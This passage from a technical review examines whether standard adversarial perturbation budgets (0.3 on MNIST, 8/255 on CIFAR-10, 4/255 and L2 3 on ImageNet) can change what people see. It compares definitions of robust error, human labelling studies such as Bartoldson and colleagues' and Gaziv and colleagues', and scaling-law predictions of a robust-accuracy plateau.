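So the lemma is a good argument against expecting any one pixel budget to cover every change that people would ignore. It does not show that 0.1 is too large for MNIST or that 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found that training at budgets below 0.1 made MNIST networks miss more label changes, but that is evidence about how training affects a network's response to changes larger than its budget, not evidence that labels change within 0.1.

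### Why overly robust classifiers score well

The certified MNIST networks ignore meaningful changes to an image, yet they don't do badly on ordinary test images. Such a classifier can fit the training digits as long as digits of different classes are far enough apart. To succeed on new digits as well, it must use some property that predicts the label and persists through changes large enough to alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature.

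They attribute such features to the way people assemble datasets. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Even an infinite supply of them might never include a digit with the grey strokes that their attack adds. A property only weakly related to a digit's label in general can therefore predict the label well in MNIST. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST even though it presumably has very little to do with whether a digit is an 8. L∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect this number.

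Their mathematical model makes this precise. A fair coin sets the true class, z, to +1 or −1, and each input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ is z/2, and the oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- The other d features are normally distributed with mean z/√d and variance k.

For inputs in general, k is large. If k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But the dataset is "sanitized", which in the model means k falls to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99.0% of the time. Human labelers also mislabel a small share of inputs, here 1%.

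The table compares a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂, for these values:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the dataset | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle when k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of x₁ | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 50.5% |

The true label changes when x₁ crosses zero, which takes a change of just over 0.5. At a budget of 0.4, the classifier that matches the oracle has higher robust accuracy than the one that uses the nearly irrelevant feature. At 0.99, the first classifier's robust accuracy is zero and the second's is 98.0%, even though every perturbation ball now contains a point where the second contradicts the oracle. Testing cannot reveal this mistake because the test images come from the same sanitized source as the training images.

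(The published result for x₂ is slightly higher, at least 99% for this α, because its proof leaves out the labelling mistakes. The paper also states that the most accurate classifier on this dataset is vulnerable to tiny changes. That does not follow from the distribution as written, since x₁ already contains everything the features reveal about the label, and the most accurate classifier can use it alone. Neither point affects the result about overly robust classifiers.)

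The model shows how a budget that is too large can reward the wrong feature, but the model was built to contain such a feature. For MNIST at 0.4, the certified network's mistakes on hand-altered digits are direct evidence of an overly robust feature. Whether photographs contain such features at 8/255 depends on whether their labels change within that budget.

### Other definitions of robust error

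The conflict between the two arguments depends on scoring every point in the ball against the original label. There are other options, and no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with f(x′), the classifier's answer at a changed image x′:

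- the original label, y. This is the usual definition, which they call corrupted-instance risk.
- the classifier's own answer at the original image, f(x). They call this prediction-change risk.
- the true label of the changed image, O(x′). They call this error-region risk and recommend it as the default.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the usual definition "constant in the ball" and the comparison with O(x′) "exact in the ball".

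The three agree if the classifier is right about all the original images and no permitted change alters the true label. The second condition is the label-preservation assumption, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity".

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) changes which points the classifier has to get right. It counts a change to an image only if the change preserves the label given by a reference classifier, such as human vision. To keep ordinary errors separate, it also requires that the classifier being tested was right about the image before the attack.

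Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, let the budget vary from image to image. They set it using a reference classifier that is as accurate as possible on the data and gives any point off the data the label of the nearest class. The classifier being tested must label an image x correctly and give the same label throughout the largest ball around x on which the reference classifier's label does not change.

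The table shows the share of images that count as errors under each of the five definitions in the one-pixel example. Definitions that use a budget have ε = 0.3.

| Standard | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.2 (as people judge) | Always "light" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original label | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Keep the classifier's own answer | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Match the oracle at x′ | 50% | 0% | 50% |
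| Label-preserving changes only (Suggala and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Varying budget (Chowdhury and Urner) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Only the definition that requires matching the oracle singles out the classifier that agrees with people. The definition from Suggala and colleagues no longer penalizes that classifier, but it doesn't penalize the one with a threshold at 0.5 either, because it leaves out the points between 0.2 and 0.3. It therefore removes the incentive for excessive robustness but doesn't detect it.

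The varying budget is consistent with the separation argument because its reference places the boundary halfway between the classes, at 0.5, regardless of what people see. In the fuller version of their paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), Chowdhury and Urner argue that whether a change of label is justified should depend on the process that generates the data, but this gives no criterion for images the process never generates. Their warning about fixed budgets is more useful here. They prove that for some well-separated distributions, a budget slightly above the safe value makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

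#### What "a perfect classifier exists" means under each

If the standard is to keep the original label, whether a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists depends on the data. One exists when the ε-balls around inputs from different classes don't overlap. Suggala and colleagues reach a similar condition for data whose labels are partly random. Training for robustness doesn't reduce accuracy if some classifier with the highest possible accuracy gives the same label to everything within ε of almost every input. Otherwise, weighting robustness heavily enough does reduce accuracy.

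The word "some" matters because rules that agree on the data can differ on other inputs. Thresholds at 0.2 and 0.5 are equally accurate on black and white pixels, but only the one at 0.5 gives a constant label within 0.3 of each. So the theorem correctly guarantees no loss of accuracy on the dataset, even though the threshold at 0.5 mislabels pixels of brightness 0.25.

If robustness only requires a classifier to keep its own answer when the image is perturbed, a constant classifier is trivially robust. Also requiring perfect accuracy restores the usual definition.

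If classifiers are judged by whether they match the oracle, a perfect classifier always exists, because the oracle makes no errors at any ε. Images without a class need a convention, such as ignoring them or letting classifiers answer "none". A perfect classifier exists even for a budget that lets the attacker replace the whole image, so its existence cannot help anybody choose a budget. Whether a machine can learn such a classifier remains open.

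The usual standard and the oracle standard are tied together by p, the share of test images whose label can change within the budget. Where the label changes, a classifier's answer cannot equal both the old label and the new one, so every classifier satisfies

error against the original label + error against the oracle ≥ p

A classifier can have zero error by both standards if p is zero, but not otherwise. In the one-pixel example, p is 50%, and the two errors of each classifier in the table add up to at least 50%. The guaranteed mistakes of certified MNIST networks follow from the same inequality.

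#### When the truth scores worse than a constant

Under the usual standard, the true rule can have a higher error than a classifier that ignores its input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves this for rules that require certain bits of a random binary input to be 1. Suppose the true label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and the attacker may flip one bit. The true rule fails when all three bits are 1 (1/8 of inputs) or when exactly one of them is 0 (3/8), so its error is 50%. A classifier that always answers 0 fails only on the 1/8 of inputs with the label 1, so its error is 12.5%.

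When the budget is large enough to cover the whole input space, a classifier that always gives the same answer is the best possible under the usual standard, while the true rule is still the best under the oracle standard. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the oracle standard for this reason and because its problems have many inputs near the boundary between classes. The 2023 work describes the usual standard as reasonable for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs are well separated, but doubtful for MNIST, where a 3 easily becomes an 8.

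The definitions can also disagree about how robust a classifier is. Diochnos and colleagues study the same kind of rule and show that a classifier with too many conditions looks robust because its answer rarely changes. Suppose the true rule requires 3 bits to be 1, and the classifier requires those 3 and 17 others. On random inputs, an attacker needs to flip 10 bits on average to change the classifier's answer. Making the classifier wrong takes only about 1.5 flips on average, because setting the 3 relevant bits to 1 changes the true label while the classifier nearly always still answers 0. (This classifier is already wrong on about one input in eight without any attack.)

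#### The cost of needing an oracle

The usual definition became standard largely because anybody can apply it with a labelled dataset and a classifier. Checking whether a classifier matches the oracle requires true labels for images outside the dataset. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this requires membership queries, which ask for the label of any chosen input. For images, people have to answer these queries. With real-valued inputs, even unlimited queries may not be enough to calculate the error, because each ball contains infinitely many points.

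Learning a robust classifier is also harder. Gourdeau and colleagues describe data in which the first two bits are always equal. The true label is either the first bit or the second, and no number of examples is enough to determine which. Both rules classify the original data perfectly. But once an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any classifier has an error of at least 50% against one of them. The sanitized dataset has a milder version of this problem, since its x₁ and the sign of its x₂ nearly always agree.

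They prove that if the data may follow any distribution, no learner that only receives labelled examples can efficiently learn to match the oracle, except in trivial cases. This holds even when the attacker may flip just one bit. Membership queries can help a great deal with simple rules. For example, a learner can identify a parity rule (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even) exactly with one query per input bit. No comparable shortcut is available for learning what people see in photographs.

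Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, try to get the benefit of the oracle standard without querying the oracle, by using probabilities instead of single labels. If an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and a blurrier version of it with probability 0.6, ordinary adversarial training still pushes the network towards 0.9 on both, so the true probabilities do not optimize the training objective. SCORE (self-consistent robust error) instead compares the network's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x′.

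Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change around each image, and estimates of those changes were too noisy to use. The paper proves that, for any measure of difference that obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE differs from the usual error by at most C, the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball, averaged over images. Nobody can calculate C for real photographs, but it does not depend on the network, so lowering the usual error also lowers an upper bound on SCORE. Pushing the usual error below C makes the network smoother than the true probabilities, and when the usual error is zero, SCORE equals C.

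In practice, their method replaces the usual loss with a squared error. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the ordinary accuracy of a small network trained with TRADES from 81.47% to 83.50%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 49.14% to 49.44%. For these tests, Pang and colleagues assume that changes of up to 8/255 never alter a CIFAR-10 image's most likely true label. This assumption makes SCORE's version of robust accuracy identical to the usual one.

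## What people see in CIFAR-10 images changed by at most 8/255

Changes of up to 8/255 make people see a different class in some CIFAR-10 photographs. The main evidence is a small study from 2024, in which three people and a language model labelled images that had fooled a highly robust network. By the study's rule, about 7% of the test images no longer fitted their original label. In just under 3%, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. Earlier work reported label changes on CIFAR-10 at budgets two to four times as large.

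### Evidence at 16/255 and above

Tsipras and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 0.125, or about 32/255. Attacks on a normally trained network produced images that looked like noisy versions of the originals, while attacks on an adversarially trained network often produced images that looked like members of another class. This is likely because a robust network has learned to ignore noise, so the attack has to change features that both the network and people use, such as edges and shapes.

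They add that budgets this large can change an image's true class. Their list of such budgets includes 0.3 for MNIST, which they also used to train their MNIST networks. They support the claim with example images, not a human study.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran human studies with 399 participants. Each participant labelled 25 images of a single kind: unaltered, altered to fool a network, or altered to fool both a network and people. No participant saw both an altered image and its original, so the original could not influence the answer. The L∞ study allowed changes of about 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images. Across the studies, participants often classified altered images differently from their originals. On MNIST, changing about 4% of the pixels (about 31 of 784) reduced the share of correct answers to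 3%.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, say that changes of up to 8/255 are imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and therefore don't change the true label. They say that attacks at 32/255 change the label in many cases, and that 16/255 falls in between. In one of their examples at 16/255, a frog looks partly like a deer. The effect also depends on the type of attack. Attacks that followed the gradients of a robust network changed what the image seemed to show, while attacks based on random search mostly left the class intact.

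They also found that low-contrast photographs change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. This makes sense because 16 brightness steps can erase the outline of a grey bird against a grey sky but hardly affect a black horse on snow. The label-changing distance ε\*(x) therefore probably varies a lot within CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues also relied on example images, so their conclusion that 8/255 is safe was little more than an impression.

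### Labelling the images that fooled a robust network

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had barely passed 70%. They trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, most of them made by image generators. It correctly classified 93.68% of the unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Under attack, it failed on the remaining 2,629 test images.

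Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images. They chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at their own pace over several days, so time pressure cannot explain their mistakes. They also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, was the fourth rater for the attacked versions only.

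Bartoldson and colleagues count an attacked image as valid if

- at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or
- at least one of the three people gave it the original label with high confidence.

All other images are invalid. The rule includes the second condition because confident people were usually right, while a correct answer given with low confidence may be a lucky guess. The rule classified 1,902 images as valid and 727 as invalid.

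They divide the invalid images into two kinds. In a deceptive image, a majority of the people and the network all chose the same wrong class. The published examples include a cat that acquired the features of a bird and a horse that came to look like a dog. An ambiguous image shows no class clearly. Deceptive images make up 39% of the invalid ones, which gives the following breakdown of the test set:

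| Test images | Number | Share of the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network right under attack (no human labels) | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |

Only the deceptive images are label changes in the strict sense, because the label oracle returns a different class for them, while the ambiguous images correspond to the answer ⊥. Each deceptive image therefore shows that the label-changing distance of its original is at most 8/255. Both kinds violate the assumption that every image in the ε-ball keeps the original label. An ambiguous image has no right answer, so the network can't be credited for it. On a deceptive image, the network gave the same answer as most of the people, but the benchmark marked it wrong. Crediting the network for all 284 deceptive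 images would raise its score from 73.71% to about 76.5%.

#### Deceptive images and the gap between classes

The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 0.212 within the training set and 0.220, or 56 brightness steps, between test and training images. The attack moves a test image by at most 8 steps, so when it turns a cat into something that people call a bird, the result is still at least 48 steps from every bird in the training set.

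The altered image is still clearly closer in pixel distance to the cat images than to images of any other class. Any classifier with perfect robust accuracy on this test set, including the one in Yang and colleagues' proof, would label it a cat.

#### How the rule sorts doubtful images

The rule favours counting images as valid. Suppose an image looks halfway between a dog and a horse, and each of the four raters picks one at random. The chance that at least two of them pick the original class is 11/16, or about 69%, so most such images would count as valid. One confident person is also enough for an image to count as valid, even if the other two confidently see something else.

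The standard for "deceptive" is looser than the one Tramèr and colleagues used for digits. With three people, their 70% threshold would require all three to agree on a new class, while Bartoldson and colleagues required two. But an image counts as deceptive only if the people's wrong answer matches the network's. If two people agreed on a new class, such as deer, and the network answered "frog", the image counts as ambiguous.

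Raters could not answer "none of these", so the ambiguous images are those on which they disagreed or guessed badly. The study has no direct count of images in which people recognized nothing.

### The estimate of 90.46% for people

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify 90.46% of the attacked test set correctly. On average, the three people gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 63.7%. Adding the images that the network got right gives

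(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The estimate assumes that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, which is probably a little optimistic because people make mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images too. If they mislabeled 2% of the 7,371, the estimate would fall to about 89.0%.

The same calculation for GPT-4, which labelled 1,160 of the attacked images correctly, gives 85.31%, compared with 73.71% for the attacked network. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is more robust, because the attack was aimed at the network. The same caveat applies to the people, who saw only one point from each ball, chosen to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues also make this caveat. An attack aimed directly at people would presumably lower their accuracy further.

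#### Mistakes that the perturbation causes

The network's ordinary accuracy is 93.68%, so 632 of the 2,629 failures are test images that it gets wrong even without an attack. AutoAttack normally alters only images that the network classifies correctly at first, so the raters probably saw these 632 unchanged.

The clean versions provide a control. The three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and each of them lost at least 21 points. So they got about 88.7% of the clean versions right, and their errors break down roughly as follows:

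| | Images | Share of the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on the attacked versions | 954 | 9.5% |
| Errors on the clean versions | about 300 | 3.0% |
| Difference, attributable to the perturbation | about 660 | 6.6% |

(If the published 25% is a relative fall and not a fall in percentage points, the perturbation accounts for about 5.6% of the test set.)

People mislabel roughly 10% of the perturbed images, but about a third of that error also occurs when the same people label the original photographs. The perturbation therefore lowers their accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points, and the paper overstates its effect by attributing the whole 10% to invalid adversarial images.

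The 2.8% figure for deceptive images needs a similar correction. The validity rule does not use the answers for the clean versions, so a mislabelled or confusing photograph could count as deceptive even without any change. If such cases are as common among deceptive images as among the errors overall, real label changes affect about 2% of the test set. That correction is a guess, but the published examples suggest that many real changes would remain, since their clean versions plainly show the original class.

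### Errors in both directions

There were only three raters, all from the team testing the idea. They knew CIFAR-10 well and had no special training for the task. Their web page was headed "Guess the perturbed image!", so they knew the images had been altered, and it showed their scores as they worked. The heading and the scores may have helped them. GPT-4's performance improved by about 5% when the team tried a prompt that warned of possible attacks. People who knew nothing about the attack might have misread more of the images, though they might also have taken more care than a rater with 5,258 images to classify.

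The team put a subset of the attacked images online as a quiz and offered to share more. No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the figures still depend on those three people.

The choice of images is a bigger problem than the choice of raters. AutoAttack stops at the first change that fools the network and does not search for the one most likely to alter what a person sees. If an image also fools people, that is only because this network happens to rely on some of the same features they do. A different change within the same 8/255 limit might have fooled people on many of the 1,902 valid images.

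Nobody labelled perturbed versions of the other 7,371 images, for which no attack in AutoAttack changed the network's original answer. There may be invariance-based adversarial examples within 8/255 of some of these images, but this study could not have found them. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such examples on MNIST, but Bartoldson and colleagues made no comparable attempt to fool people on CIFAR-10.

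The share of CIFAR-10 images whose label can change within 8/255 is probably at least 2%, and the study gives no upper limit. The strictest count on MNIST at 0.3 was 14%, but it came from an attack designed to change what people see, so we can't conclude from the two figures that 8/255 is the safer budget.

Bartoldson and colleagues also show the problem in one image from the weaker ten-step attack they use to train networks, again at 8/255. The image is labeled "horse" but could pass for a dog or something between the two. The researchers call this result preliminary and don't estimate how common such images are.

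### The predicted plateau near 90%

The other half of the paper predicts how robust accuracy grows with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, with 6 to 316 million parameters and mostly 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, one formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

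where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines errors on clean images with changes in the network's output under attack. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 0.48.

To convert loss into accuracy under attack, they fitted a straight line to the trained networks:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

At a loss of 0.48 this gives an accuracy of 89.8%, the plateau near 90%. Imperfect generated images raise the constant term. With images as good as those from their best generators, it is about 0.56, and accuracy plateaus at only about 84%. The formula describes existing networks well. For the record network, with data of that quality, it gives a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%.

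Getting near the plateau by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. Matching the human figure would require an estimated 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network needed a little over 10^21 operations.

#### How firm the plateau is

The 90% plateau is a long extrapolation. The best network has a predicted loss of about 0.70, well above the limit of 0.48. The straight line has to bend somewhere, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. A second formula, which handles poor training data better, puts the limit at 0.52, where the same line gives 86.8%. The accuracies in the fit also tend to be about one point higher than AutoAttack would give, because they come from a simpler attack. The high eighties would be a fairer summary than 90%.

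The plateau is also specific to one way of training one family of networks (WideResNets) without the test images. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images scored far above it under a ten-step attack at the same budget, so it is not a limit on every classifier, which is what the Bayes-error calculations are meant to estimate. The paper's evidence does not establish its claim that perfect robustness is impossible.

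#### Two estimates that agree

Bartoldson and colleagues find the match between the plateau and the human estimate of 90.46% reassuring. The two are independent in one useful respect, since the scaling formula used no human labels and was not itself used in the human study. If invalid images do limit the scores networks can learn to reach, both methods should show signs of that limit.

The human figure and the scaling estimates could be close by chance, because both could have come out differently. Of the 90.46 points in the human figure, 73.71 come directly from the network's own score. Another network would have failed on different images, and the attack would have changed them in different ways. An attack on a weak network mostly adds noise that doesn't stop people from recognizing the images, so the same calculation could easily give people a much higher score. The human figure also includes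 about 3 points of error on clean photographs. Without that error it would be about 93%, while the scaling estimates run from about 87% to 90%.

There is no strong reason to expect people to fail at the same point where networks stop improving. A network can learn to give an ambiguous image its original label because doing so raises its benchmark score, but people have no such incentive. The plateau in network performance may therefore largely reflect the limits of current training.

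### A benchmark without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which leaves 9,273:

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The filter removes only images that the network got wrong, so the network's score had to rise. People do not reach 100% after filtering either, and still miss about 330 of the 1,902 valid images on average.

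The filter is a reasonable correction to this network's score but a doubtful fixed benchmark for other networks, because an image's validity depends on the attack as well as the original photograph. An attack on another network may leave one of the 727 photographs recognisable or make one of the remaining 9,273 unrecognisable. A fair comparison would need new human labels for every network.

### Robust accuracy since 2024

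The record has moved very little. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, without retraining it. Their method works on the values that pass between the network's layers. For each channel (a group of values that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image), it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. It then replaces any value a that lies close to the mean:

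output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The method replaces them with a constant, which barely reduced ordinary accuracy. A single setting, α, controls how much it removes. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the method raised the best result from 84.97% to 87.28%. Part of the gain could come from making attacks less effective at finding changes that still exist, because attacks have no gradient to follow wherever the method replaces a value.

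In July 2026, Bunzel still listed 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, in a comparison that included no models from after 2024. Invalid images account for only a small part of the remaining errors. The network that holds the record failed on 2,629 images, of which 727 were invalid, and fewer than 300 of those were deceptive. In the other 1,902 failures, the network misclassified an image whose original class was still recognisable under the study's rule.

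## Evidence from larger photographs

Nobody seems to have run an ImageNet version of the test that found label changes on CIFAR-10, in which people labelled every image that had fooled a highly robust network. Researchers have tested people on larger photographs in other experiments, but mostly with changes well above the usual ImageNet budgets of 4/255 under L∞ and about 3 under L2.

One way to compare the two budgets is to ask how far each lets an attacker move every colour value at once. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Moving each of them by k steps on the 0-to-255 scale changes the image by an L2 distance of

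√150,528 × k/255 ≈ 1.52k

An L2 budget of 3 therefore allows about 2 steps per value if the change is spread evenly, half as many as the L∞ budget. The L∞ ball fits inside an L2 ball of radius 6.1, so any change with an L2 size above 6.1 exceeds both budgets. An L2 attacker can also concentrate the whole change in a small part of the picture.

The main experiments come from three papers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for weaker effects without a time limit. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks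 to find changes that strongly affect people. (ANNs are artificial neural networks.)

| Experiment | People | Size of change | Steps per value | Viewing time | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | L∞ 32/255 | up to 32 | 63 or 71 ms | Which of two classes is it? |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, single pictures | 50 | L∞ 32/255 | up to 32 | no limit | Cat or dog? |
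| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | about 390 per experiment | L∞ 2/255 to 16/255 | up to 2 to 16 | no limit | Which of two altered pictures looks more like a given class? |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | L2, mostly up to 30 | up to about 20 | 200 ms | Which of nine classes is it? |

### Errors at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that made ten networks mistake one class for another, such as a cat for a dog, and tested whether the same perturbations misled people. They showed a burst of high-contrast patterns after each photograph to stop people from processing it further. As a control, they also showed people photographs with the perturbation added upside down, so that it was the same size but no longer matched the picture.

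People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reanalysed the same data, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, for example cat or dog for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They picked the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

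Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation size at which, in their judgement, a person with unlimited time would still see the original class, and they do not claim to have changed any labels. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this judgement for cats and dogs by removing the time limit. At eight times the usual budget, people got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Some of the extra errors may have happened only because the perturbation covered a detail people needed.

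Individual images can differ from the average, however. Elsayed and colleagues also show a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, an image they left out of the experiment. The attack makes the cat look more like a dog even when viewed for a long time, and they judged by eye that a change of 8/255 already has some effect. A photograph that is already close to another class probably has a much smaller label-changing distance than a typical one.

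### Biased choices and changed labels

In their other experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. With changes of 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget, they chose the copy pushed towards the class in question 52% of the time. A network not used to make the changes chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the size of the change.

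A bias like this can appear even if everybody would still give the picture its original label, because people had to pick the more catlike of two omelettes. Suppose a change raises the share of people who would call a picture a cat from 1% to 3%. An experiment with enough trials will detect the increase, but the label oracle's answer stays the same because nearly everybody still sees an omelette.

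Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people agree with networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement on adversarial images depended on which answers people could choose from. Agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for this and other details of the design. Asking both questions about the same pair removes part of this problem, since someone who prefers the sharper copy would choose it both times.

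A side test by Veerabadran and colleagues is more relevant to labels. People classified single altered pictures and made relatively few errors even at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. This is the best evidence that 4/255 preserves broad classes. Its main weakness is that the attack targeted ordinary networks, which poorly predict what changes human perception.

Some newer studies have tested only whether people notice a change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process both pictures and text, people looked through 50 pictures, half of them altered, and spotted 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* included 4/255, on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels,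 but people again judged only whether each picture had been altered.

### Changes found with robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues attacked networks that they had trained to withstand L2 changes of 3, a common training budget, and showed people the resulting pictures. The nine possible answers were dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

At an L2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular class, about 60% of answers named that class, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. By the paper's estimate, people's answers withstand random noise of the same size, and attacks on an ordinary network hardly affect them. Blending in a photograph of the target class does not work either, because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart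 and a change of 30 covers less than a quarter of that distance.

Haste probably does not explain these results, because no masking patterns followed the pictures and the results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Many of the pictures therefore probably have a new true label. For the average to reach 60%, at least a fifth of the pictures must have looked like the target class to most viewers.

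But 30 is ten times the usual L2 budget. With the most effective network, the share of answers naming the target first passed 10% at a size of about 9. This figure is rough because some of the published scores for this threshold fall outside the range of sizes that the paper gives for the calculation. A size of 9 is three times the usual L2 budget, and at about 6 steps per value it also exceeds the L∞ budget. With an average of 10%, at most a fifth of the pictures can have looked like the target to most people, and perhaps far fewer did.

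Smaller image changes might suffice with a better model to guide the attack. The changes had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as often as a similar robust network's, perhaps partly because the attack was designed for networks. Gaziv and colleagues also tried L∞ limits and judged by eye that the effects were comparable, but their main measurements are for L2.

*L-WISE* (2024) supports the idea that robust networks can find features people use. Its teaching method selects training pictures by difficulty and uses a robust network to enhance them. People who learned new categories this way did better on unaltered pictures, although selecting by difficulty may account for some of the gain.

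Robust networks are still far from classifying images exactly as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. One network might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers without a time limit.

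A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other people at least 85% of the time. Each of the four networks, all trained at 4/255, matched people's answers 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures that targeted it. Seventeen other robust networks, which the pictures did not target, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people.

Reznik and colleagues did not keep their pictures within 4/255 of real photographs, so the disagreement does not show that this budget is too large. But it suggests that an attack guided by a robust network can miss changes that would alter what people see. It also means that a robust network cannot replace human labellers for checking a budget.

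### Replacing or hiding the object

An attacker can change an image's true label without using a network, by painting over the object. Tramèr and colleagues turn a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of L2 size 19, and a hermit crab into a strawberry with a change of size 22. In both cases, a random change of the same size leaves the original object intact.

Both replacements change the image by more than six times the usual L2 budget of 3, so they do not show that this budget is too large. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that excessive invariance is not yet apparent on ImageNet because nobody can train networks to withstand such large changes.

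They add that the problem will arise in any dataset with small objects, since hiding a small object takes only a small L2 change. The cost depends on the object's contrast as well as its size. If covering an object changes n colour values by c each, the L2 size is c√n, which gives these limits:

| L2 budget | Change to each value | Largest area the attacker can repaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33 pixels, about 6 by 6 |
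| 3 | 0.1 | 300 pixels, about 17 by 17 |
| 19 | 0.3 | 1,337 pixels, about 37 by 37 |

The usual L2 budget can therefore hide only a tiny or faint object. Under L∞, the object's size makes no difference, because the attacker can change every pixel value in the picture. But each value can change by at most 4 steps, so only objects that barely stand out from their background are at risk.

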